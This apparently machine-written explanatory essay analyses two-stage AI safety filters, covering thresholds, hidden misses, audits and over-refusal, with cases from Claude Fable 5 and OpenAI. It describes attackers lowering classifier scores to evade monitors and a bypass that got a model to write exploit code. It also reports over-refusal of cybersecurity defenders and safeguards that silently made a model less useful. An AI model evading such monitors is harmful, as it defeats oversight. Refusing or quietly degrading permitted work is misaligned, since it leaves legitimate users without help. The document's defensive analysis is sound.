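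Two-stage screening saved more computing on test data than in production. On the red-team conversations used to compare probes, a cascade with a probe let through fewer attacks than the larger text classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computing. Because the probe uses almost no computing, a hundredfold saving means escalating about 1% of exchanges. In production, Anthropic's probe escalated 5.5%, which reduces the saving to roughly eighteenfold.

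Even so, the added computing is small. If the baseline needed 23% extra computing, as the original 2025 system did, 3.5% of that would be about 0.8% of the computing used to run the guarded model. Anthropic's own figure is about 1%.

### A final decision that uses both scores

When the probe escalates an exchange, the production-grade system calculates

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

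Both scores are on the probe's usual scale, where 0 means a probability of 50%. Suppose the system blocks anything with a final score above 0.

| Probe score | Classifier score | Final score | Anthropic's rule | Fast-and-frugal tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0.75 | Block | Release |
| −2 | 2 | −0.20 | Release | Block |

Under both rules, an exchange that the probe doesn't escalate continues, regardless of what the classifier's output would have been. The rules disagree on escalated exchanges because in the tree the classifier's output alone determines what happens to them.

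The difference comes from the graded scores, not the weights. If both stages returned only yes or no, the sum could reproduce a tree because the probe's weight (0.55) exceeds the classifier's (0.45), as the result from Woike and colleagues implies. With graded scores, a large enough classifier score can overcome the probe's larger weight.

Anthropic combined the scores because, on the red-team conversations, the probe and the larger text classifier together let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. Combining two text classifiers helped much less, although it used more computing. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights on the same data they used to measure the result, which makes it look better than it should, but probably only slightly, since equal weights did nearly as well. In theory, equal weights are also the right choice for two well-calibrated scores with independent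 errors.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks with a browser and other tools. Its system card describes a biology filter with the same two tiers as the later GPT-5.4 monitor, a topic classifier and a reasoning model. The filter covers all of the agent's traffic and checks users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers.

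| Tier | What it has to recognise | Hit rate | Precision | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology | 96.0% | 73.7% | Sample resembling production traffic |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biology | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult cases |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology-related content. Like Anthropic, it accepted extra escalations from the first stage in order to miss less. At this hit rate and precision, the classifier escalates about 130 items for every 100 biology-related items in the traffic. If 3% of traffic were about biology, it would escalate about 3.9%. OpenAI doesn't report the real share or the cost of the second tier, so we can't calculate how much the cascade saves.

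The monitor's figures look poor partly because of how OpenAI chose the test cases. Some were attacks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, and others were on the border between low-risk and high-risk biology. Biology experts labelled them all. If half the cases were dangerous, a precision of 64.7% would mean a false-alarm rate of 46% and a d′ of about 1.1. On ordinary traffic, the monitor would presumably separate dangerous from harmless content much better, but precision could still be low because dangerous content is rare.

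Multiplying the two hit rates gives a combined rate of 80%. This is at best a rough estimate for difficult cases, because the tiers were tested on different data and the topic classifier's hit rate applies to all biology, dangerous or not. Improving the monitor would help most, since a perfect monitor would raise the combined rate to 96%, while a perfect topic classifier would raise it only to 84%. The filter also checks several points in each conversation, so it may have more than one chance to catch an attack.

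The filter matters only when the model itself fails to refuse. On difficult prompts from testers with doctorates in relevant fields, ChatGPT agent gave a safe response 87.9% of the time without the filter. If the filter caught 80% of the unsafe responses, users would still receive an unsafe answer to about 2.4% of these prompts. The true figure could be higher, because prompts that get past the model's training may also be more likely than most to get past the filter.

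OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company extended the same two tiers to all traffic from its GPT-5 reasoning models. It repeats the earlier results without new tests, on the grounds that the classifiers are the same. But chatbot conversations may differ from agent tasks in ways that change the results.

The GPT-5 card also describes a stricter arrangement for some people who use the model through another company's service. If OpenAI has already flagged such a user, it may hold back each answer until the monitor has cleared it. For others, the monitor may run while the model writes. This limits the delay to users who are more likely to be asking for something harmful.

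In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for what it classes as high cybersecurity capability. The hit rates for biology may not hold for the model's cybersecurity monitor, because they depend on how easily each tier can recognise the subject it screens for.

The published figures don't show whether OpenAI's filter or Anthropic's is better, because OpenAI reports hit rates on labelled examples, while Anthropic reports how often paid attackers succeeded and how much traffic the filter refused.

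### When a cascade saves money but adds no accuracy

Rafe and Das (2026) provide independent evidence on cascades in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. They studied decision gates, which are points where a model chooses among fixed options and a program acts on the choice without human review. For example, an assistant might route each customer request to one of 150 handlers.

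Their first stages were decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. If the highest probability reached a threshold, the program accepted the option with that probability. Otherwise it sent the question to the second stage and used that answer. Rafe and Das chose the thresholds on separate data to avoid overstating the cascades' performance.

Their main comparison covers 28 cascades, each with either a commercial decision model called Jev or Google's open language model Gemma-4-31B as its second stage. Twenty-two were no more accurate than the better of their two stages alone. The other six were more accurate by 0.2 to 1.3 percentage points, all differences small enough to be due to chance. Only ten of the 28 cost less than running the second stage on everything.

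The table shows six of the cascades. "Requests" are the customer requests, and "workflows" are 2,000 simulated business decisions about matters such as invoices and security incidents.

| Task | First stage | Second stage | Escalated | First alone | Second alone | Cascade | Cost relative to second alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | this-that-model-1.0 | Jev | 25% | 86.3% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 0.43 |
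| Requests | this-that-model-1.0 | Gemma | 30% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0.37 |
| Requests | Kev-9B | Jev | 56% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 91.0% | 1.08 |
| Workflows | Jev | Gemma | 39% | 73.2% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 0.52 |
| Workflows | Laya (English) | Gemma | 99% | 36.6% | 74.1% | 74.1% | 1.02 |
| Workflows | Nimble-9B | Jev | 86% | 68.5% | 73.2% | 73.2% | 7.55 |

Rafe and Das explain these results with an identity:

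cascade accuracy = first stage's accuracy + escalated share × (second stage's accuracy − first stage's accuracy, both on the escalated cases).

In the first row, escalating a quarter of the requests raised accuracy by 6.4 points, so the second stage must have been about 26 points more accurate than the first on those requests. The combined system can beat the second stage alone only if the first stage is more accurate than the second on the requests it keeps. Here it was more accurate by about 1.8 points, or 8 of the 600 requests.

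To save money without losing accuracy, the first stage only needs to be as accurate as the second on the cases it keeps. The cascade then matches the second stage's accuracy and runs it less often. In the second row, the cascade equalled Gemma's accuracy at 37% of the cost. Its first stage derives from a model trained on examples of the same task, which helps explain why it recognised the requests it could handle.

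A cascade can fail to save money because its first stage is too inaccurate or too expensive. Laya was so inaccurate on workflows that the best threshold escalated almost every case, so almost every case incurred the cost of both stages and got the second stage's answer. Nimble-9B cost almost seven times as much per decision as Jev, so using it as the first stage could not save money however few cases it escalated.

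The invented service's pass-exit cascade also saves money without reducing errors. Compared with checking everything, it cuts the cost of checks from 100 units to 53 but raises the cost of errors from 60 to 73. The cost of errors falls below 60, to 46, only when the service adds the two scores, as Anthropic does. Rafe and Das's cascades discard the first answer when they escalate, so they can't gain accuracy this way.

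Their results don't transfer directly to output filters. The tasks contain no harmful text and no attackers, and accuracy counts every mistake equally. Their cascades can also accept any answer at the first stage, whereas the first stage of the filters at Anthropic and OpenAI can release an output but not block it. The identity still applies if the average cost of errors replaces accuracy.

The benchmark also shows that requiring a guarantee on the error rate can greatly increase escalation. With a threshold chosen on separate data to keep errors near 5%, Jev could settle 93% of the customer requests by itself. Requiring 90% confidence that the error rate would stay within 5% reduced that share to 53%. In a cascade, the escalated share would rise from 7% to 47%.

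Rafe and Das also tested Jev on requests that belonged to none of the 150 handlers. At a threshold that kept errors on ordinary requests near 5%, Jev confidently assigned 31% of these unfamiliar requests to a handler. A first-stage filter could similarly release a new kind of attack with high confidence. In *Typed Decision Models*, Tang and Zheng (2026) review 28 early papers on such models and report that confidence became less informative on adversarial examples. They also warn that a second-stage judge may repeat the first stage's confident mistakes, so escalation may correct few of them.

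A single small classifier trained on labelled examples from each task outperformed all 28 cascades. DeBERTa-v3-large, which has fewer than half a billion parameters, reached 95.3% on the requests and 79.3% on the workflows, while the best cascades reached 94.2% and 74.9%. A developer with enough representative examples should therefore test a well-trained single classifier before building a second stage.

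## Finding the misses and counting the false alarms after release

Once a filter is in use, its false alarms are easier to find than its misses. A user whose harmless question is refused can complain, and the developer has a record of the flag. A harmful output that the first stage releases looks like any other released output in the records, so the developer may learn of it only if someone later traces an attack back to the conversation.

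### Why the first stage looks perfect

Medicine has the same problem. Doctors usually follow a positive test with a biopsy or scan but rarely do so after a negative one, so most of the test's misses go unrecorded. In 1983, the statisticians Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for the resulting distortion, known as verification bias.

Suppose 1,000 patients take a test and 200 test positive. Doctors examine all 200 and find that 100 are sick. They also examine 80 of the 800 patients who tested negative and find 4 more who are sick. Among the patients examined, the test caught 100 of the 104 who were sick, a hit rate of 96%. But the doctors examined only a tenth of the negatives, so the 800 probably include about 40 sick patients, and the real hit rate is closer to 100 ÷ 140, or 71%. Scaling up like this works only if the doctors chose the 80 at random, or by characteristics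 they recorded and can adjust for. If they picked the patients who looked ill, scaling up would overestimate the misses.

In a cascade with a pass exit, the second stage never checks what the first stage releases. Every harmful output on record is therefore one the first stage escalated, so its hit rate appears to be 100%. Begg and Greenes's correction doesn't work here, because there are no checked negatives to scale up. To estimate the true hit rate, somebody has to check a sample of the released outputs.

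### What a random audit can show

In the invented service, the first stage of the pass-exit cascade releases 47% of all outputs and misses 1.9% of the harmful ones, so about 1 in 249,000 released outputs is harmful. A random audit of 100,000 released outputs would contain 0.4 harmful ones on average, and two out of three such audits would contain none.

An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3 ÷ *n* with 95% confidence. Here the limit is 3 harmful outputs per 100,000 released, which is 0.14 per 10,000 outputs of all kinds. The first stage escalates 0.98 harmful outputs per 10,000, so its miss rate could be as high as

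0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.98) = 12.5%.

That is more than six times the true rate. At 12.5%, the first stage's misses alone would cost 140 units per 10,000 outputs, more than the cascade's total expected cost of 126.

Auditors would need to check about 2.5 million released outputs to find ten harmful ones, and even then the true number could plausibly be half or nearly twice their estimate. If they wrongly label just 1 harmless output in 100,000 as harmful, most of their findings will be mistakes, so someone has to check each finding again.

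The second stage's misses are also hidden unless someone audits the outputs it passes. In this service, they outnumber the first stage's misses, 4.9 to 1.9 per million outputs.

### Getting more from each check

The developer can sample more heavily just below the escalation threshold, where misses are more common. In the invented service, the band within half a standard deviation below the threshold contains 74% of the harmful outputs that the first stage releases, and 40% of all released outputs. Suppose an audit takes 80,000 outputs from this band and 20,000 from the lower scores. The band then has twice its natural share of the sample and the lower scores have a third of theirs, so each harmful output found in the band should count as half, and each one found below it as three. These weights give an unbiased estimate of the total number of misses.

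The audit would find only about 0.6 harmful outputs, instead of 0.4. A filter with d′ = 2 doesn't separate the two groups well enough for its scores to be much help in finding misses. Even an output at the threshold has only a 1 in 86,000 chance of being harmful. Heavy sampling near the threshold could also miss a new attack that gets very low scores, because the audit would check few low-scoring outputs.

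The method works far better on outputs that the second stage passes. That stage's scores are much more informative, and about 1 in 180 of the outputs just below its threshold is harmful.

A service can afford a large audit if it runs the second stage silently on a sample of released outputs and has people read only the ones flagged. Checking 2.5 million outputs would cost 25,000 units and produce about 2,500 false flags and nine or ten correct ones, so people would read about 2,500 outputs instead of 2.5 million. If each reading costs 1 unit and the service handles 100 million outputs a month, the audit would add about 2% to the service's monthly cost of errors and checks.

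A silent run can't find harmful outputs that both stages miss. If the second stage also missed half of the ten harmful outputs that the first stage missed, the run would find only the other five. The shared misses have little effect on the choice of the first threshold, because escalating those outputs wouldn't have stopped them. But leaving them out can make the estimate of how much harm the service lets through much too low.

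The easiest way to measure misses is to plant test cases. If the developer sends 1,000 known harmful texts through the first stage and it releases 19, its miss rate on such texts is probably between 1% and 3%. But attackers may write quite different texts, to which this result doesn't apply.

Account information could narrow the search for misses more than the score does. If 1% of the traffic came from suspicious accounts and contained half of the misses, an audit of 100,000 released outputs from those accounts would find about 20 misses. Anthropic already considers "a range of account trust signals" for Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, but it does so to reduce false positives.

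### People who review rare cases

Human reviewers also miss a larger share of harmful outputs when harm is rare. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of these misses were slips, because people had got used to answering "absent" quickly. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. Wolfe's group later tested more realistic images of luggage and found that people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. In signal detection terms, rarity made people's thresholds more conservative and left their sensitivity about the same.

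The effect also appears among professionals. In a 2013 study led by Karla Evans, researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

These experiments used images, so the size of the effect may differ for people who read model outputs. If the effect does carry over, it is likely to make auditors miss more harmful outputs than people who handle appeals, because auditors see them far less often. In the invented service, about 15% of the outputs that the cascade blocks are harmful, compared with 1 in 249,000 of those that the first stage releases. If auditors missed 30% of harmful outputs, finding none in 100,000 would be consistent with a first-stage miss rate as high as 17%, rather than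 12.5%.

Wolfe's group found that short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback kept people's thresholds for reporting a target lower afterwards. Airports use a related method, projecting images of fictional weapons into X-rays of real bags. A developer could plant harmful texts in the auditors' work, which would also measure how many the auditors miss.

### How the right threshold moves

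A threshold can become wrong even if nobody changes the filter, because the base rate and the text that harmless users and attackers write both change. The table shows three changes to the invented service, per million outputs, with the first-stage threshold and the second stage's error rates held fixed.

| Change | Outputs escalated | Outputs blocked | Misses | Share of harmless outputs it should now escalate |
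|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 624 | 7 | 53% |
| Harmful outputs become ten times as common | 53.2% | 1,463 | 68 | 89% |
| Harmless outputs score half a standard deviation higher | 71.8% | 811 | 7 | 75% |
| Harmful outputs score one standard deviation lower | 53.1% | 613 | 18 | 95% |

A rise in the base rate barely changes the escalation rate, but it more than doubles the number of blocks. If many chemists started using the service, scores for harmless outputs might rise. That would raise the escalation rate immediately but barely change the best threshold.

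Attackers who learn to lower their scores are much harder to notice. Misses rise from 7 to 18 per million, but the escalation rate stays the same and blocks fall by 2%, which a developer could mistake for good news. The filter's d′ has fallen to 1, and the service should now send almost everything to the second stage. The developer would discover this only by checking released outputs or planting test cases that copy the new technique.

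Harmless users adapt as well. Someone whose request triggers a safeguard can often get past it by editing the message and retrying, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Others use a different company's model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between models, as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. If the people with the most false alarms leave, the measured false-alarm rate falls even though the filter hasn't improved.

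### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, available to a small group of vetted partners. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user.

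Anthropic made its safety margin, the benign requests it blocks as a precaution, much larger than in any earlier launch. It preferred to release early with overly broad safeguards rather than later with narrower ones. A bug bounty programme found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial.

Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards by using standard cancer terminology. The filter was probably working as intended, since Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology requests, but this was still a false alarm for him.

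A different safeguard caused more anger. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), described measures that would, without telling the user, make Fable 5 less useful for developing frontier language models. Anthropic expected the measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations had used the model as much as the average organization, the measures would have affected at least 30% of their traffic.

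Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologized, made these safeguards visible, and had flagged requests fall back to Opus 4.8. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change. In an explanation that Willison also quotes, the company said that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, whereas invisible ones can be narrower and have very few false positives.

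This argument fits the theory. An attacker learns from every visible block that the last attempt scored too high, which makes it easier to find wording that scores lower. The developer may then need a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. But an invisible false alarm does more damage than a visible one, because the user doesn't know that the answer is worse than it should be and so has no reason to try elsewhere. The developer also misses the complaints that would have revealed the mistake. Anthropic acknowledged the drawback of visible blocks, telling Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

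### A bypass and its price

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Their method led the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not immediately verify users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The controls ended on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with the new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more routine coding.

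When Anthropic tested other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, this miss gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere, so its cost, as β defines it, was close to zero. Blocking the technique would hinder ordinary programmers, which then looks like a poor trade.

The tradeoff looks better if the harm from the miss includes harm to Anthropic and its customers, who lost the model for nearly three weeks. A developer may reasonably include that, but it should know which harms it is counting, because a threshold chosen to avoid another suspension could be much stricter on users than one chosen to prevent cyberattacks.

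### Under 5% of sessions and 0.05% of queries

According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, whereas the company's earlier production-grade system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, refused 0.05% of queries. These rates aren't directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts queries. The earlier system also covered only help with weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's safeguards covered cybersecurity and most of biology as well.

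A session also contains many queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of triggering a flag, a session of about 103 queries would have a 5% chance of at least one. Some long coding sessions may contain that many queries, but most chats don't, and in practice flags cluster in a few sessions. The broader scope therefore probably explains most of the gap. Both figures include correct flags, so neither is a false-alarm rate.

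Independent testers recorded much higher rates on some tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects their results from June. Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index and about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Vals AI, another tester, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

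The overall fallback rate can be low even when one group of users triggers a fallback in most of its sessions. Suppose specialists account for 4% of sessions, and 90% of their sessions trigger a fallback, compared with 1% of everyone else's. The overall rate would be 4.6%. If all the specialists left, it would fall to 1%.

### What a fallback costs

A fallback usually hurts the user less than a refusal. In Vals AI's tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions the filter had blocked, and 56% when those questions counted as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% for those it handed to Opus 4.8, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder.

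Less harm per false alarm justifies a lower threshold. Suppose the hypothetical service uses only its low-compute filter, and a fallback harms a user a fifth as much as a refusal.

| Response to a flag | β | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 560 | 157 | 717 |
| Fallback | 2 | 74% | 8.9% | 257 | 178 | 435 |

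The service as a whole does much better with fallbacks because it catches far more harm. But harmless users as a group end up slightly worse off, because each false alarm is a fifth as bad for them but there are more than five times as many.

The calculation assumes that a flagged attacker gets no useful help from the weaker model. If the weaker model helps somewhat, a miss does harm only to the extent that the stronger model's answer helps more. This also implies that a less capable model should have a less sensitive trigger. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that exchanges on Opus 5 do fall back less often for cybersecurity than those on Fable 5.

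A fallback affects some users much more than average. The conversation then stays on the Opus model unless the user changes it back, and changing back may trigger the filter again because the original request is still in the conversation. The checks also cover files, search results and other material that the user didn't type. Companies that use Fable 5 through the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback themselves.

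### Who gets the false alarms

A biologist may not be able to use a weaker model instead, because the work needs the abilities that the filter restricts. Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 and 5.1 for professional biology research and drug development, and tells people who use them for routine cybersecurity to expect high fallback rates. These users get more false alarms than others and lose more from each one. A threshold based on the average loss from a fallback doesn't reflect this difference. If most people lose 0.1 units from a fallback and a virologist loses 1 unit, the average will be close to 0.1 because few users are virologists.

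In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) measured how unevenly refusals can be distributed within one profession. The data company Scale AI analysed 2,390 exchanges from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a false alarm.

| Task | Requests refused |
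|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to incidents | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |
| All requests | 12.2% |

Refusals were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload". Telling the model that the work was authorized didn't help. When the researchers rewrote prompts to remove claims of authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

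The study measured refusals by the models themselves, not by separate filters, so its percentages don't apply to Fable 5's classifiers. The classifiers face the same difficulty, though, because they also have to judge from text in which defenders and attackers use the same words. A claim of authorization is poor evidence on its own, because an attacker can make the same claim.

Campbell recommends that systems establish authorization outside the prompt. Anthropic does this with its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which give vetted organizations access to models with looser safeguards. In signal detection terms, vetting creates a group with a lower base rate. If harmful requests are a tenth as common among verified users, β is ten times as high for them, so the filter should require much stronger evidence before blocking. This helps only verified users, and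 a student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a drug company does.

### Better sensitivity or a moved threshold

Anthropic has reduced Fable's interventions three times since July. It described the August biology update and covered the September changes in *Made with Fable 5.1*. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the figures for November.

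| Date in 2026 | What changed | Reduction that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| August | Rewrote the biology rules and retrained the classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September (Fable 5.1) | Made the cybersecurity safeguards more precise and allowed searches for vulnerabilities | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |
| November (Fable 5.2) | Released a new model with updated safeguards | About 55% fewer blocks overall: 60% fewer in cybersecurity, 40% fewer in biology |

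If these figures could be compounded, biology interventions would be about 91% below their level at launch, and cybersecurity interventions about 84% below their level before September. The figures come from different products and tests, so this is only a rough guide.

Interventions can become less frequent because the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests better, because its threshold is higher, or because the company has decided to allow things it used to block. The September change, which allowed searches for vulnerabilities, was of the third kind. Anthropic says the August update made the classifier better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones, which could serve good or harmful ends, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving towards the harmful side. The improvement may therefore come from both better separation and a higher threshold, and nothing published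 shows how much each contributed.

The fallback filter in the invented service has a hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 8.9%. An 85% cut would bring the false-alarm rate down to 1.3%. If the developer achieved this only by raising the threshold, the hit rate would fall to 42%. To keep the hit rate at 74%, d′ would have to rise from 2 to about 2.9. Users would see the same reduction in fallbacks in both cases.

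When harm is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so we can't tell from the number of interventions whether the hit rate rose, fell or stayed the same. Anthropic describes the September reduction both as 60% fewer false positives and as about 60% fewer interventions, and these two figures would be almost equal in any of the three cases.

Evidence about misses has to come from elsewhere. Outside testers found no critical jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. This makes a large loss of robustness less likely, but there could still be many smaller misses, and Anthropic gave no miss rates for the biology update.

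The company could settle the question by running the old and new classifiers on the same labelled requests, with the same definition of harm, and publishing the miss and false-alarm rates of each. It could also audit the requests on which the two disagree. In the invented service, if the developer had only raised the threshold, about 1 in 2,300 of the newly released outputs would be harmful. A sample of 100,000 of them would contain about 43 harmful outputs, enough for a useful estimate. If sensitivity had improved instead, the new classifier would also catch harmful outputs that the old one had released, offsetting the new misses.

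Anthropic has some of the data for this because it keeps traffic on Fable models for 30 days by default, partly to find new attacks and false positives. Under its planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, business customers' data would stay on their own infrastructure, and they would by default do any human review themselves. This would protect their privacy but could make it harder for Anthropic to draw a random sample from all its traffic.

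In late November 2026, many cybersecurity and biology queries to Fable 5.2 still went to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Cybersecurity queries went to Opus 4.8 and biology queries to Opus 5. Security teams and life scientists could apply to the verification programs if the filters affected their legitimate work.
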